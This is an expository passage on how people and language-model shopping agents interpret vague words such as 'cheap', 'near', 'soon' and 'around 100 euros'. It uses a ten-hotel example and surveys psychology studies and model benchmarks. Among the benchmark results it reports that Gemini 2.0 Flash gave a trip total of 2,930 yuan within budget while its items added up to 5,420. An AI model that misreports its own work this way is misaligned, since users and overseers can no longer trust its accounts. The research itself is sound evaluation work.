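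Niedrich, Sharma and Wedell (2001), in *Reference price and price perceptions*, tested range-frequency theory on prices. On one rival account, people compare a price with a single typical price, such as the average of those they have seen. The two accounts make different predictions when individual prices change but their average stays the same. If H, I and J all charged about 178 euros, the mean of the ten prices would still be 109.90, so F would look as cheap as before to someone who compared it with the mean. On range-frequency theory, F's score would rise from 0.38 to 0.43. Niedrich and colleagues concluded that consumers compare a price with specific members of the category and not with its prototype. This is evidence against "below the mean" as a description of how people judge prices, although the mean is easy to compute.

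Their third experiment compared prices that people remember with prices in front of them. The results suggested that people give the extremes more weight when they judge from memory. A traveler who never sees the hotel list has to judge from memory. If she remembers room prices between 40 and 120 euros, F is about 69% of the way up her range, but if she remembers prices between 60 and 300 euros, it is only 15% of the way up.

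### Prices that are too low

Market researchers have long known that a lower price can be worse, although the discussion so far assumes otherwise. They still use four questions that the Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp introduced in 1976. Respondents give the price at which a product would be so cheap that they would doubt its quality, the price at which it would be a bargain, the price at which it would start to seem expensive but still worth considering, and the price at which it would be too expensive to consider.

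Suppose the traveler answers 60, 80, 120 and 170 euros. Rooms between 60 and 80 euros are then cheap in the sense she wants, so hotels B, C and D qualify. Hotel A, at 58 euros, is just below her minimum. An agent that books A because it certainly counts as cheap would be picking a room she distrusts.

The 60-euro floor is compatible with Graff's constraint that if one hotel is cheap, any hotel that costs less is cheap too, as long as the floor is part of what the traveler wants and not part of the meaning of "cheap". She can agree that A, at 58 euros, is cheap, even very cheap, and still not want it. Van Westendorp's first question ties the floor to doubts about quality. If A has several hundred good reviews, the price is no longer her only evidence of quality, and she might gladly pay it. An agent that treated the floor as part of the meaning of "cheap" would leave A out despite the reviews.

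Market researchers normally ask a sample of buyers the four questions and plot the share who would find each price too cheap or too expensive. The answers are hypothetical, since nobody has to pay. They also depend on what respondents already expect prices to be, so a traveler who doesn't know the city may set a minimum price that excludes good rooms.

### How far "near" reaches

A common way to study "near" is to ask people who know an area which of its places are near which others. Fisher and Orf did this on a university campus in 1991, and so did Worboys (2001), in *Nearness relations in environmental space*. Environmental space is space too large to take in from one spot, so people learn its layout by moving around in it. Worboys could measure how near two places were by the percentage of participants who considered them near.

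Schockaert, De Cock and Kerre summarize the results in *Location approximation for local search services using natural language hints*. Nearness was neither symmetric nor transitive, although weaker versions of both properties seemed to hold. The distance between a kiosk and a cathedral is the same in both directions, but people may readily say that the kiosk is near the cathedral and hesitate to say that the cathedral is near the kiosk, since the cathedral is the landmark they use to locate other things. No single distance threshold can reproduce both answers.

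In the request "a hotel near the center", the center is clearly the landmark. But "near" is not symmetric, which becomes a problem if the agent learns the word from the wrong kind of page. Schockaert and colleagues point out that a list of nearby hotels on a famous attraction's website must be interpreted differently from a list of nearby attractions on a hotel's website. It is less surprising, given the sorites paradox, that "near" is not transitive either. A chain of hotels, each near the next, can lead from the main square to the airport.

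Worboys also examined whether people who were undecided about a pair of places thought the places were both near and not near, or neither. The answers gave some support to "neither". If travelers think the same way, they would neither call some hotels near the center nor reject them as far from it, and an agent short of options could consider those hotels next.

What counts as near also depends on the size of the objects. A plant is near a window at a few centimeters, while Mercury is near the Sun at tens of millions of kilometers. Other objects in view can also have an effect. In *Context Affects Scale Selection for Proximity Terms*, Burigo and Coventry had participants in three experiments rate how well "near" and "far" described scenes with an extra object, and concluded that context affects the scale people apply. People's attitudes toward the object matter too. Schockaert and colleagues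 repeat an example in which a shop one kilometer away may be far, but a toxic waste dump at the same distance is very near.

A Montreal survey shows how much travel habits affect what people call "near". In the fall of 2022, when the city was building a 67-kilometer light rail line, 4,065 residents said in the survey whether construction was under way near their home, work or school. For each place where they said it was, Dove-McFalls, Victoriano-Habit and El-Geneidy (2025), in *Close, but how Close?*, measured the distance by road to the line.

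| Group | Number | Median distance of places called near |
|---|---|---|
| Near home | 1,892 | 2.3 km |
| Near work or school | 927 | 850 m |
| People who mostly walk, cycle or use public transport | 373 | 850 m |
| People who mostly drive | 699 | 1.6 km |
| People with no main way of traveling | 1,730 | 1.9 km |

Dove-McFalls and colleagues suggest that drivers cover long distances with little effort, while people who walk or take the bus notice each extra kilometer. They attribute the short distances around workplaces to the smaller area that people use there.

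These medians are not thresholds, since half of the people who said the construction was near their home lived more than 2.3 km from it. An agent that used them as thresholds would book F for someone who mostly walks, E for a driver and C for someone with no main way of traveling. So it would help an agent to know whether the traveler is bringing a car. But construction is a nuisance, more like the dump than the shop, and people may call it near at distances they would not accept for a hotel.

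Distance predicted the answers only weakly. Each additional kilometer lowered the odds of someone calling the construction near by 9% for homes and by 14% for workplaces and schools. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.) Among people living equally far from the line, those who mostly walked or cycled had 56% lower odds than those who mostly drove. At 9% per kilometer, that gap equals the effect of living almost nine kilometers farther away. Women's odds were 30% lower than men's, which equals the effect of almost four kilometers. The odds for people over 65 were about twice those for people under 30. Some of these gaps may reflect who had heard about the project, because residents who didn't know about it could hardly call it near.

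### What hotels call near

Schockaert and colleagues collected descriptions of hotels from websites covering 56 American cities and measured the straight-line distance between each hotel and the places it was described as near. The table leaves out the shortest and longest fifth of the distances for each phrase, because errors in matching names and addresses had produced some absurd values.

| Phrase | Uses | Middle three-fifths of distances |
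|---|---|---|
| "across the street" | 36 | 0.09 to 0.54 km |
| "within walking distance" | 114 | 0.38 to 1.8 km |
| "near" | 39 | 0.46 to 9.2 km |
| "close" | 24 | 0.87 to 9.5 km |

By this standard all ten hotels on the list are near the center, including A at 4.5 km. "Within walking distance" is much narrower, probably because walking limits the distance. A traveler who uses that phrase gives the agent considerably more information than one who says "near".

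Schockaert and colleagues suspect that hotel owners, who want to fill rooms, are not always fully honest about location. They tested whether hotel descriptions use words for nearness at greater distances when the place is famous. This was true of "within walking distance", but the pattern was reversed for "near", perhaps because famous places tend to be in city centers, where everything is closer together. Neither result is secure, as there were only 15 uses of "near" for lesser-known places and 24 for popular ones.

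Short stated distances were also unreliable. In 26 cases a page put the hotel half a kilometer or less from some place, and in about four-fifths of them the real straight-line distance was more than twice the stated one. Faulty addresses may again explain part of this, since even a small error is large relative to a distance of 300 meters. For stated distances above five kilometers, the middle three-fifths of the real distances were between 0.64 and 1.04 times the stated figure, which is reasonable given that roads are longer than straight lines. An agent can avoid the problem by computing distances from map coordinates instead of taking them from the hotel's description.

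### Near to what?

The distances on the hotel list are measured to a single point, but a city center is an area with vague boundaries. In 2003, Montello and colleagues gave people maps of Santa Barbara, California, and asked them to draw the border of downtown. They also asked people to mark the area they were completely confident was downtown and the area they were about 50% confident was downtown. Marking these two areas separately makes sense only because people can tell the core of a downtown from the parts that may or may not belong to it.

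Measuring distance to a single point can badly distort the result when the landmark is large. In the hotel descriptions, the middle three-fifths of distances for "adjacent" extended to 3.7 km, about seven times as far as for "across the street". Schockaert and colleagues found that writers often used "adjacent" for parks and famous streets, which the map data recorded as single points, so a hotel facing a park's gate could still be far from the point used for the park.

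Whether an agent measures distance to a point on the map or to the edge of the center can change which hotel it books. Suppose the center is a circle with a radius of half a kilometer around the point. Hotels H, I and J are inside it, F is 200 meters from its edge, and E is 600 meters from its edge. If "near" means within one kilometer, the cheapest hotel that qualifies is F when the agent measures to the point and E when it measures to the edge. The agent would also have to decide whether a hotel inside the center counts as near it. Such a hotel would suit a traveler who wants to walk to dinner, but not one who asked for "near" to avoid the noise of the center.

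### "Recently", "just" and the missing data on "soon"

Researchers have studied words for time less than adjectives such as "tall". Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) studied the English expressions "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*. Native speakers read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated how well "Tom had his birthday recently" described the situation. The survey covered six events, from brushing teeth to marriage, each at seven elapsed times. One hundred people rated each event, giving 16,800 ratings, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

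Their model separates what the event contributes from what the word contributes, and it does so in two steps. The first turns the time t since the event into a number x:

x = ½ · [1 + erf(t / (√2 · σ_e))]

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. At the moment of the event x is 0.5, and it climbs toward 1 as time passes. The parameter σ_e, which differs from event to event, controls how slowly it climbs. The second step turns x into the predicted rating for a word:

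rating = exp(−½ · ((x − μ_a) / σ_a)²)

This is a bell curve centered on μ_a with width σ_a, and each word has its own values. They are 0.45 and 0.09 for "recently" and 0.48 and 0.04 for "just". Both centers are below 0.5, where x starts, so the ratings for these two words only fall as time passes.

Take a vacation that ended a month ago. The fitted σ_e for vacations is 396,579 minutes, about nine months, and a month is 43,800 minutes, so x comes to 0.544. The predicted rating is 0.58 for "recently" and 0.28 for "just". To see how the event changes the result, one can solve the equations for the time at which "recently" drops to a rating of 0.5:

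| Event | "Recently" falls to 0.5 after about |
|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 2 hours |
| Birthday | 31 days |
| Vacation | 39 days |
| Sabbatical | 11 weeks |
| Year abroad | 4 months |
| Marriage | 7.5 months |

The published values for the words are given to only two decimal places, so these times could be off by about a fifth in either direction. The word's two parameters are the same for every event, but the time it covers is about 2,500 times as long for a marriage as for brushing teeth. Kenneweg and colleagues think that an event's usual duration and frequency determine its σ_e, as a 1985 study proposed, but six events are too few to work out the rule.

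The factorized model's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.20 on average. A simpler approach, which fits a separate bell curve to every pair of event and word, had the same average error but needed 24 curves, while the factorized model needs ten functions. Adding a new event to the factorized model requires one new function instead of four new curves. Part of the 0.20 error comes from disagreement among the raters, which no single curve could remove. The researchers measured the error on the same ratings they had used to fit the model, so it does not measure how well the model would predict ratings for a new event.

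All four expressions refer to the past. "Soon" refers to the future, and none of the survey's sentences contained it or concerned a delivery. Like "recently", "soon" seems to need a σ_e for each kind of product, since a pizza that arrives in two hours has not come soon, while a made-to-order sofa that arrives in two weeks has. But for rare purchases, "recently" can cover a longer time than "soon". Someone who buys a desk lamp every ten years can say for weeks afterward that she bought one recently, but she would not accept a delivery weeks from now as soon.

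Unlike "recently", "soon" can also involve a deadline. If the traveler's old lamp broke and she needs a new one by Friday to study for an exam, a lamp that arrives on Saturday is not soon enough, even if every other shop takes ten days. The missing survey could still use Kenneweg and colleagues' approach, with products instead of events and waiting times instead of elapsed times. Without such data, an agent has to turn "soon" into a date based mainly on the product's normal delivery times and whatever it knows about why the buyer wants the product.

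### Comparing the three scales

Price, distance and time all start at zero, but that zero is more useful for some than for others. For time, zero is the present moment, which buyer and agent share. For distance, it means being at the landmark, which is clear for a train station but not for a city center. No hotel room costs zero euros, and in range-frequency theory the lower anchor is instead the cheapest price the person has in mind. If hotel A, which is cheaper than F, closed, F's score would fall from 0.38 to 0.34 and F would seem slightly cheaper.

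In the measurements, words for time depend most on the item, differing by a factor of 2,500 between brushing teeth and marriage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey on time deliberately included very different events, whereas the Montreal survey covered one rail line. "Cheap" would span a similarly enormous range if a study included both pencils and houses. For an agent, it is more useful to compare the products it handles. An agent that books only hotels deals with a single kind of product and can concentrate on the city, the season and how the traveler gets around. One that shops for everything has to interpret "soon" differently for groceries than for furniture.

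Disagreement between people is hardest to compare because each field measures it differently. In Montreal, a statistical model based on people's distance from the line, how they traveled, and their age, gender and income could barely separate those who called the construction near from the rest. The probability of "near" it gave the first group was on average only 11 percentage points higher. For time, the average error was 0.20, but it varied between expressions. It was 0.16 for "just", 0.18 for both "recently" and "long time ago", and 0.28 for "some time ago", the only one of the four that refers to the middle of the scale. "Cheap", "near" and "soon" each refer to one end of a scale. If they behave like "just" and "recently", people will agree fairly well about the clearest cases, and most of the disagreement will be over hotels like E, F and G.

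## How language models turn these words into numbers

When a traveler asks a purchasing agent for a cheap hotel, a language model usually decides whether E, F or G qualifies. The model was trained on a great deal of text in which people call prices cheap or expensive, so it may predict quite well how people use those words, but its own choices may not follow that usage. Some researchers have asked models to judge prices and adjectives and compared the answers with people's. Others have given models a vague instruction and recorded the number they produced. A model's revealed threshold is the one its answers or actions imply, and it can differ from the threshold the model would give if asked.

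### What models know about prices

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people. The human answers came from an experiment Kao and colleagues published in 2014 about the prices of an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop. The models estimated how likely someone was to buy each item at a given price (the price prior) and how likely the buyer was to think that price expensive. They also read short scenes in which a friend asks Daniel whether his new kettle was expensive and he answers "It cost $50", or $51, or $5,000. They then estimated how likely it was that the kettle had really cost each of 16 prices.

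The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together.

| Judgment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely each price is | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| How likely the buyer is to find it expensive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| What the item really cost, given what the buyer said | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

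The high correlations in the first two rows come from tests with prices of about $50, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000. A model could come close to such a correlation just by knowing, for example, that a kettle costs nearer $50 than $5,000. The ten hotels cost from 58 to 240 euros, a range that would fit between the two lowest test prices. The models had a good general idea of prices, but these tests were too coarse to show whether they would judge 95 euros for a room as travelers do.

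The third row is much worse because the models took stated prices too literally. People who hear that a kettle cost $5,000 assume that the speaker is exaggerating. Of the models, only Claude became steadily more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose. People were also slightly more likely to interpret a number like $51 as exact than a round one like $50. The models showed the opposite pattern, strongly favoring exact readings of the round numbers.

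Both mistakes could affect a booking. A traveler who writes "I'm not paying a thousand euros for a room, find me something cheap" is complaining, and an agent that sets its limit at 1,000 euros excludes no hotels, since even hotel J costs only 240. A traveler who mentions 95 euros may be quoting her employer's reimbursement limit, while one who mentions 100 is probably rounding. An agent that interprets numbers as the models do would treat the 100 as exact and the 95 as approximate.

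To find the source of the problem, Tsvilodub and colleagues then put each language model's own estimates of prices and of "expensive" into a Rational Speech Act model, extended to allow for speakers who want to convey annoyance about a price rather than the price itself. With two settings tuned to the human data, the Rational Speech Act model's interpretations correlated with people's at above 0.9. The language models' estimates were therefore good enough, but the models failed to use them when asked directly.

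Prompting helped somewhat. One worked example about a toaster, with the reasoning written out, raised the correlations in the third row to between 0.56 and 0.60. A simpler example, which only stated what toasters normally cost, worked better, giving correlations of 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.60 for Claude and 0.77 for Gemini. This suggests an easy precaution, which is to have an agent write down what rooms normally cost in the city before it interprets anything the traveler wrote about price.

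### "Cheap" is at the low end

"Expensive" applies to the high end of the price scale and "cheap" to the low end. In an early experiment, a model did much better at the high end of a scale than at the low end, though the scale was strength, not price.

Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code that is now several generations old. Its prompt contained a short program about tug-of-war players, whose strengths followed a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The model had to translate "Jack is strong" into a line of code stating that Jack's strength is greater than some number. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, which produced a distribution over thresholds instead of a single answer. People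 read the same sentences and set the threshold with a slider.

For "strong", "very strong" and similar phrases, the model's distribution resembled people's. "Weak" means that strength is below some threshold, and the model set that threshold too high, so it counted too many players as weak. The only sentence about low strength on which it matched people was "Jack has at most average strength", which isn't vague. Two distributions could count as similar without being very close, because the statistical test checked only whether they were more alike than they would be after random shuffling.

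"Cheap" also sets an upper limit, so a model with the same fault would set the limit too high and pay too much. On the hotel list, raising the limit from 91.50 to 110 euros adds hotels F and G. The risk seems real but moderate. In the tug-of-war program, the variable was called "strength", so the model had to reverse the scale to interpret "weak", and a model must likewise reverse a column of prices to interpret "cheap". But "cheap" appears beside prices countless times in the advertisements and reviews that models are trained on, while tug-of-war players rated out of 100 probably never appeared in the training text.

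A later dataset gives some reason to worry less. *MASP* (Gao, Ding and Liu, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on questions in English and Chinese. A typical item states that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asks whether it follows that a plant of another height, from about 60 to 140 cm in 2 cm steps, is tall, very tall or slightly tall. Stronger modifiers such as "extremely" raised the models' thresholds, as they raised people's, and the pattern was similar for low-end adjectives like "short". The comparison with "weak" is not quite fair, though, because each question supplied a clear case each of "tall" and "short", while a traveler who asks for a cheap hotel rarely adds that 60 euros would be cheap and 200 expensive.

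The models did worse with words that weaken an adjective. People were most willing to call a plant "relatively tall" or "slightly tall" at middling heights, around 110 cm, and less willing when it was taller. The models kept becoming more likely to apply these phrases as height increased. In Chinese, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.90 or more for plain and strengthened adjectives, but at only 0.74 to 0.78 for weakened ones. If models treat price the same way, they would interpret "a relatively cheap hotel" much like "a very cheap hotel" and treat A as the best example of both, even though a traveler who chose the milder phrase may well have been trying to avoid A.

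In a second experiment, Lipkin and colleagues gave the tug-of-war program three leagues, with average strengths of 30, 50 and 70, and asked about players who were, for instance, very strong for a novice. The model's thresholds resembled people's for 17 of 18 sentences, even when the sentence only implied the league, as in "someone new to the game". So even an old model could choose a threshold within a comparison class, here a league, when the prompt contained the averages. An agent's designer can supply the same kind of information, for example the normal price of a room by city, season and number of stars.

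### The right average with too little spread

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) is the broadest comparison of people and models so far, and it uses the party game Wavelength. In the game, one player sees a target between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and another player uses the clue to guess the target. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot to cold, one clue was "early winter", and people's average guess was 76.3. The study used two targets on each of 50 scales, including one from cheap to expensive. Forty people and 13 models guessed each target.

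In most model families, the best model's guesses had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The published results pool all 50 scales, so they don't show how well the models did on "cheap" and "expensive".

A position on that scale also doesn't give a price. The study points out that some people may place "iPhone" nearer to expensive than "Toyota", because they compare an iPhone with other phones and a Toyota with other cars. A model that correctly puts a capsule hotel at 10 and a palace at 95 still needs price data for each.

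The models differed from people mainly in spread. Forty people gave a wide range of guesses for most clues, while a model's guesses clustered tightly around one or two values. Asking a model the same question a hundred times is therefore a poor way for an agent's designer to estimate the chance that each hotel counts as cheap, which the Rational Speech Act model provided. If the model calls F cheap 98 times, this mostly shows that the model is consistent, and far more than two travelers in a hundred might disagree with it.

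### Ten words and five numbers

Unlike the earlier tests, Tabach's (2026) in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* required a model to act on a vague word. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, controlled how the staff of a simulated company divided their time among three tasks. It had to enter a percentage in response to instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". Tabach tested ten words in the place of "slightly" and ran each version 30 times, first with no information about the current percentage and then with ten different starting points. He repeated everything with the model's output made more random, for 6,620 runs in all.

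With no starting point and the lowest randomness setting, the model mostly just separated weak words from strong ones. The ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every run. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model interpreted it as an instruction to be moderate. The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" the highest.

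It is hard to say how bad this is, because Tabach had no human answers to compare with, and many people would struggle to explain how "marginally" differs from "mildly". He also did not test the instruction without such a word, so the model may enter 50% for any request for more.

When the prompt stated the current percentage, that starting point affected the output far more than the word did. In separate tests, the starting point accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranking of the outputs and the word for 8%. Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose someone always adds 5 points for "slightly" and 15 for "significantly". Starting from 10%, she gets 15% or 25%, and starting from 50%, she gets 55% or 65%. Her results differ by 40 points between starting points but by only 10 between words, even though each word has a fixed meaning for her.

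The differences between words faded as the current value rose, and the shrinking room below 100% does not fully explain why. When the current value was 0% or 5%, strong words led to results about 40 points higher than weak ones. At 50% the gap was 5 points. At 75% all ten words gave 80%, even though 25 points were left. At 89% the model began to refuse increases. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no change in any of 30 runs, and "dramatically" raised the value in only one, while the weaker words still produced small increases. "Drastically" usually raised the value to about 91%. It is odd that "drastically" and "dramatically" had opposite effects, though declining an increase for which there is no room may be sensible.

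In a purchase, the closest equivalent is a follow-up request. A traveler who has seen hotel H at 128 euros might ask for "something slightly cheaper", which suggests G, or "something much cheaper", which suggests E or below. If she has seen B at 64 euros, both requests lead to A, the only cheaper hotel. Tabach's results suggest that a model might stop distinguishing the two requests even when several cheaper options remain. They also suggest that an agent should be given the price she is reacting to, because without a starting point the model's number looked more like a default than an answer.

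Tabach included a few prompts with exact numbers, and the model entered those numbers correctly every time. The model had difficulty only when it had to choose a number for a vague word.

### "Around 100 euros"

People often give an approximate amount. "Around 100 euros" is still vague, but it gives an agent much more information than "cheap" does. It also has two thresholds, one below 100 and one above.

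*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such amounts. The researchers, who work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, built a simulated shop with 291 tasks, such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. Every task came with coupons and a budget in yuan. The team ran 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

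To decide what "around" should allow, Li and colleagues asked 35 people for the lowest and highest payments they would still consider "about" a given amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above that amount. The researchers settled on 15% either way, with a minimum of 5 yuan, and rounded the limits outward, so "around 300 yuan" could mean anything from 250 to 350.

| Budget wording | Example | Outputs within the budget |
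|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | "should not exceed 350" | 85% |
| Approximate amount | "around 300" | 49% |
| Explicit range | "between 250 and 350" | 87% |

The last two rows make an unusually clean comparison because both wordings impose the same limits and the researchers assigned wordings to tasks in effect at random. Agents that could keep a total between 250 and 350 when given both numbers often failed to do so when asked for "around 300". In 36% of the outputs for approximate amounts, the agent spent less than the lower limit, so at most 15% can have gone over the upper one. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat "around N" as a maximum. Every model did worse with approximate amounts than with the other two wordings, so the problem is not limited to small models.

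The requests also asked the agents to make the best use of the coupons, which may have encouraged them to spend less. An explicit lower limit rules out spending below it, but "around 300" does not, and an agent told to save money could reasonably have preferred 230. A benchmark without coupons might find a smaller gap.

It is also unclear whether a buyer would mind paying 230 yuan. The 35 people said which payments they would call "about 300 yuan", but nobody asked them whether paying 230 would annoy them. It surely would not if the goods were identical, but a lower total usually means different goods. Li and colleagues included the lower limit because someone who names 300 yuan is also indicating the quality she expects.

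In the hotel list, "a hotel for around 100 euros" covers E, F and G, at 88, 95 and 110 euros, under either the 15% rule or the survey's medians. An agent that treats 100 euros as a maximum excludes G and adds A to D, and if it also tries to save money, it books A at 58 euros. The traveler might have named 100 euros to avoid a room like that. If she would be happy with any decent room up to 100 euros, writing "up to 100" is safer.

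### How far is "close"?

Researchers have directly estimated revealed thresholds for distance. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked eight small open models whether pairs of places were close to each other or far apart. The places were 506 wards (local electoral districts) in English cities. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X close to Y?" Others listed three wards and asked which one was close to Y, or which one was far from it.

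The researchers grouped the pairs by whether a model had treated them as close or far, then drew a smooth curve of the distances in each group. They took the distance where the two curves crossed as the model's revealed threshold. They then did the same for places in the United States. The percentages in the table show how often a model's answers agreed with its own revealed threshold. Guessing would give about 50% on the yes/no questions and about 33% on multiple choice.

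| Model | UK, yes/no | UK, multiple choice | US, yes/no | US, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 km (70%) | 43.2 km (41%) | 1,824 km (49%) | 1,366 km (43%) |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 km (60%) | 44.0 km (40%) | 1,226 km (59%) | 1,571 km (32%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 19.7 km (64%) | 28.1 km (44%) | 345 km (80%) | 1,486 km (33%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 km (57%) | 44.9 km (37%) | 1,583 km (53%) | 1,453 km (38%) |

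Llama's two British figures are the most striking. On the same map, the distance it treats as "close" seems to rise from 17 to 43 km when the question becomes multiple choice. On American data, the distance falls from 1,824 to 1,366 km. Radouane and colleagues think the three named wards act as anchors, shifting the model's answers toward the scale of the dataset.

The multiple-choice figures may show even less than that, because of how the researchers built the options. They labeled two wards "close" if the distance between them was at most 47.76 km, a figure they call the mean distance between wards in one passage and the median in another. (The same choice between mean and median decided whether hotel F was cheap.) A "close" question offered one ward within 47.76 km and two farther away, and a "far" question offered the reverse. The mix of distances therefore changes at 47.76 km, so a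 program that picked wards at random would also have a revealed threshold near that value. Most of the models did barely better than random on these questions, so a threshold of 43 or 44 km is weak evidence that they had any such idea of "close".

The yes/no figures for Britain are more trustworthy. Llama and the two Mistral models in the table all have thresholds between 17 and 21 km, and their answers agree with those thresholds well above chance. Even so, three in ten of Llama's answers conflict with the threshold that fits them best. For the United States, Llama's agreement is no better than chance, so its threshold of 1,824 km means very little. Mistral-7B-v0.3 does seem to have used "close" fairly consistently there, with a threshold of about 345 km. It is reasonable for "close" to cover longer distances on a continental map, and people would probably use it that way too, but the study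 has no human answers to show how far.

None of these distances helps with booking a hotel, because all ten hotels would count as close. The models were asked about districts scattered over a region, and hotels need a different comparison class.

In a further test, Radouane and colleagues gave the models the distance between the two wards and the rule that up to 47.76 km counts as close. The models then had only to compare two numbers, but their accuracy on yes/no questions stayed around 50%. Larger models do not seem to have this problem, since Claude Haiku entered exact numbers without error and the shopping agents kept to explicit limits about six times in seven. For such models, an explicit number in the request is usually enough. A designer who runs a very small model to save money should have ordinary code compare the prices and distances.

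### Finding an agent's own threshold for "cheap"

Newer models will probably handle prices and adjectives better than some of these results suggest. Most of the models described here are small or have since had successors, and larger or more capable models matched people more closely in the Wavelength game and in Gao and colleagues' dataset. It is less clear that newer models will choose numbers more consistently, because the problem with "around 300" appeared in large commercial models that could obviously do the arithmetic.

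A designer can measure this for a particular agent, but not just by looking at which hotel it books. If the agent receives the list of ten hotels and a request for a cheap one near the center, and books F, that doesn't show that its limit for "cheap" is 95 euros. The limit could be high enough to include G, with the agent choosing F because it is both cheaper and more central, or it could be a little below 95 euros, with F's location making up for its price.

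Offering one hotel at a time avoids the problem. The agent gets the same request, but only one central hotel has a room. The designer raises the room's price from 58 euros toward 240 in separate runs and notes the price at which the agent stops booking and reports that it found nothing cheap. That price is the agent's revealed threshold. If the agent says, when asked, that "cheap" means up to 90 euros, but books the only room at 150 without comment, its stated threshold doesn't predict what it will spend. Each price needs several runs because four of Tabach's ten words gave varying results even with the randomness at its lowest setting.

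The designer can then change one thing at a time, for example by adding sold-out luxury hotels to the page. An agent that pays more because of them is copying the human habit that range-frequency theory describes, which its user would not want. "Not expensive" should allow higher prices than "cheap", because some rooms are neither cheap nor expensive. If an earlier message mentioned a 150-euro room in another city, that price should have little effect on what counts as cheap in the city being searched.

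The same method would work for "soon", with a single desk lamp for sale and a delivery date that gets one day later in each trial. Repeating the test with a pizza and a made-to-order sofa would show whether the agent adjusts "soon" to the product or uses the same number of days for everything.

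## How search systems apply a vague word to a list of options

An agent looking for "a cheap hotel near the center" usually gets its options from a search system, which has its own method of applying words like "cheap" and "near". Designers developed most of these methods long before language models could shop. In the example of the ten hotels, changing only the method can change whether the traveler ends up in E, F or another hotel.

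### Labels written in advance

The simplest method is to label every hotel before anyone searches. MultiWOZ, a collection of about ten thousand written conversations released in 2018, worked this way. People playing tourists in Cambridge typed requests to people playing an assistant, who looked up the answers in a database. The database marked each hotel as cheap, moderate or expensive and placed it in the center, north, south, east or west of the city. Researchers used the conversations for years to train and test dialogue systems, which only had to copy the word "cheap" into the price field because someone had already decided which hotels were cheap.

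Suppose the person who built the hotel database called rooms up to 80 euros cheap and rooms up to 130 euros moderate, and counted hotels within 1 km as central. Hotels A to D are then cheap and F to J are central, so no hotel is both. If the traveler settles for "moderate", she gets F, G and H in no particular order, although H costs 33 euros more than F. She doesn't get E, which at 88 euros is the cheapest moderate hotel, because it is 100 meters beyond the 1 km limit.

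Fixed labels have one advantage over a threshold computed from tonight's vacancies. When a trade fair fills every hotel except I and J, both keep the label "expensive", and the search correctly finds nothing cheap. But if hotel B triples its price for the fair, it is still labelled "cheap".

Some recent travel benchmarks also settle the meaning of "cheap" before the agent starts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TravelEval*, tested language models on 1,150 requests for trips between Chinese cities. Another model wrote the requests, following a template that assigned each trip to an economy, medium or high cost class. An economy trip allowed between 100 and 500 yuan per person per day, plus 500 yuan for the journey there and back. The template then computed

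budget = (daily amount × days + journey) × people

and rounded the result. For two people traveling for three days, an economy budget could be anything from 1,500 to 4,000 yuan, depending on the daily amount drawn. The finished request stated the resulting number, so the model being tested never had to decide what "economy" meant.

Even when the budget was given as a number, no combination of model and prompting method in the main comparison stayed within it on more than 38% of requests, while a hand-written planning program did so on 92%. Gemini 2.0 Flash once reported a total of 2,930 yuan against a budget of 3,000, though the items in its plan added up to 5,420. An agent with access to tools stayed within the budget on 57% of a sample of about 250 requests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can probably add up costs correctly. But a high score would only show that they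 can plan a trip within a given limit, not that they can set a sensible limit for someone who wants a cheap trip.

*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the vague word in the request but attached it to a label. Each of its 500 requests for a trip to Philadelphia mentioned a "cheap", "moderate" or "expensive" budget, and the price data came from the review site Yelp. In one version of the task, models called search tools that accepted "Cheap budget" as an input and returned the matching hotels, restaurants and attractions.

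A simple program that filtered the listings by the requested preferences and then chose nearby places satisfied every preference in its plans. It did this without understanding the word "cheap", so a perfect score isn't evidence that a language model understands it. The best language model produced an acceptable plan for 18% of requests when it had to search the full data itself. When the researchers filtered the data first, the best result was 67%. An acceptable plan could miss up to a quarter of the preferences in a category, so it might include a restaurant outside the requested price range.

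### Filters and near misses

Most booking sites let the user set limits, such as a maximum price and distance, and an agent can fill these in itself. If it interprets "cheap" as at most 100 euros and "near" as at most 1 km, the only result is F, and the traveler never learns that E is only 100 meters too far away. With a price limit of 90 euros, F disappears too, though it is only 5 euros over. The traveler then sees an empty page, just as they would if every hotel in the center cost 300 euros.

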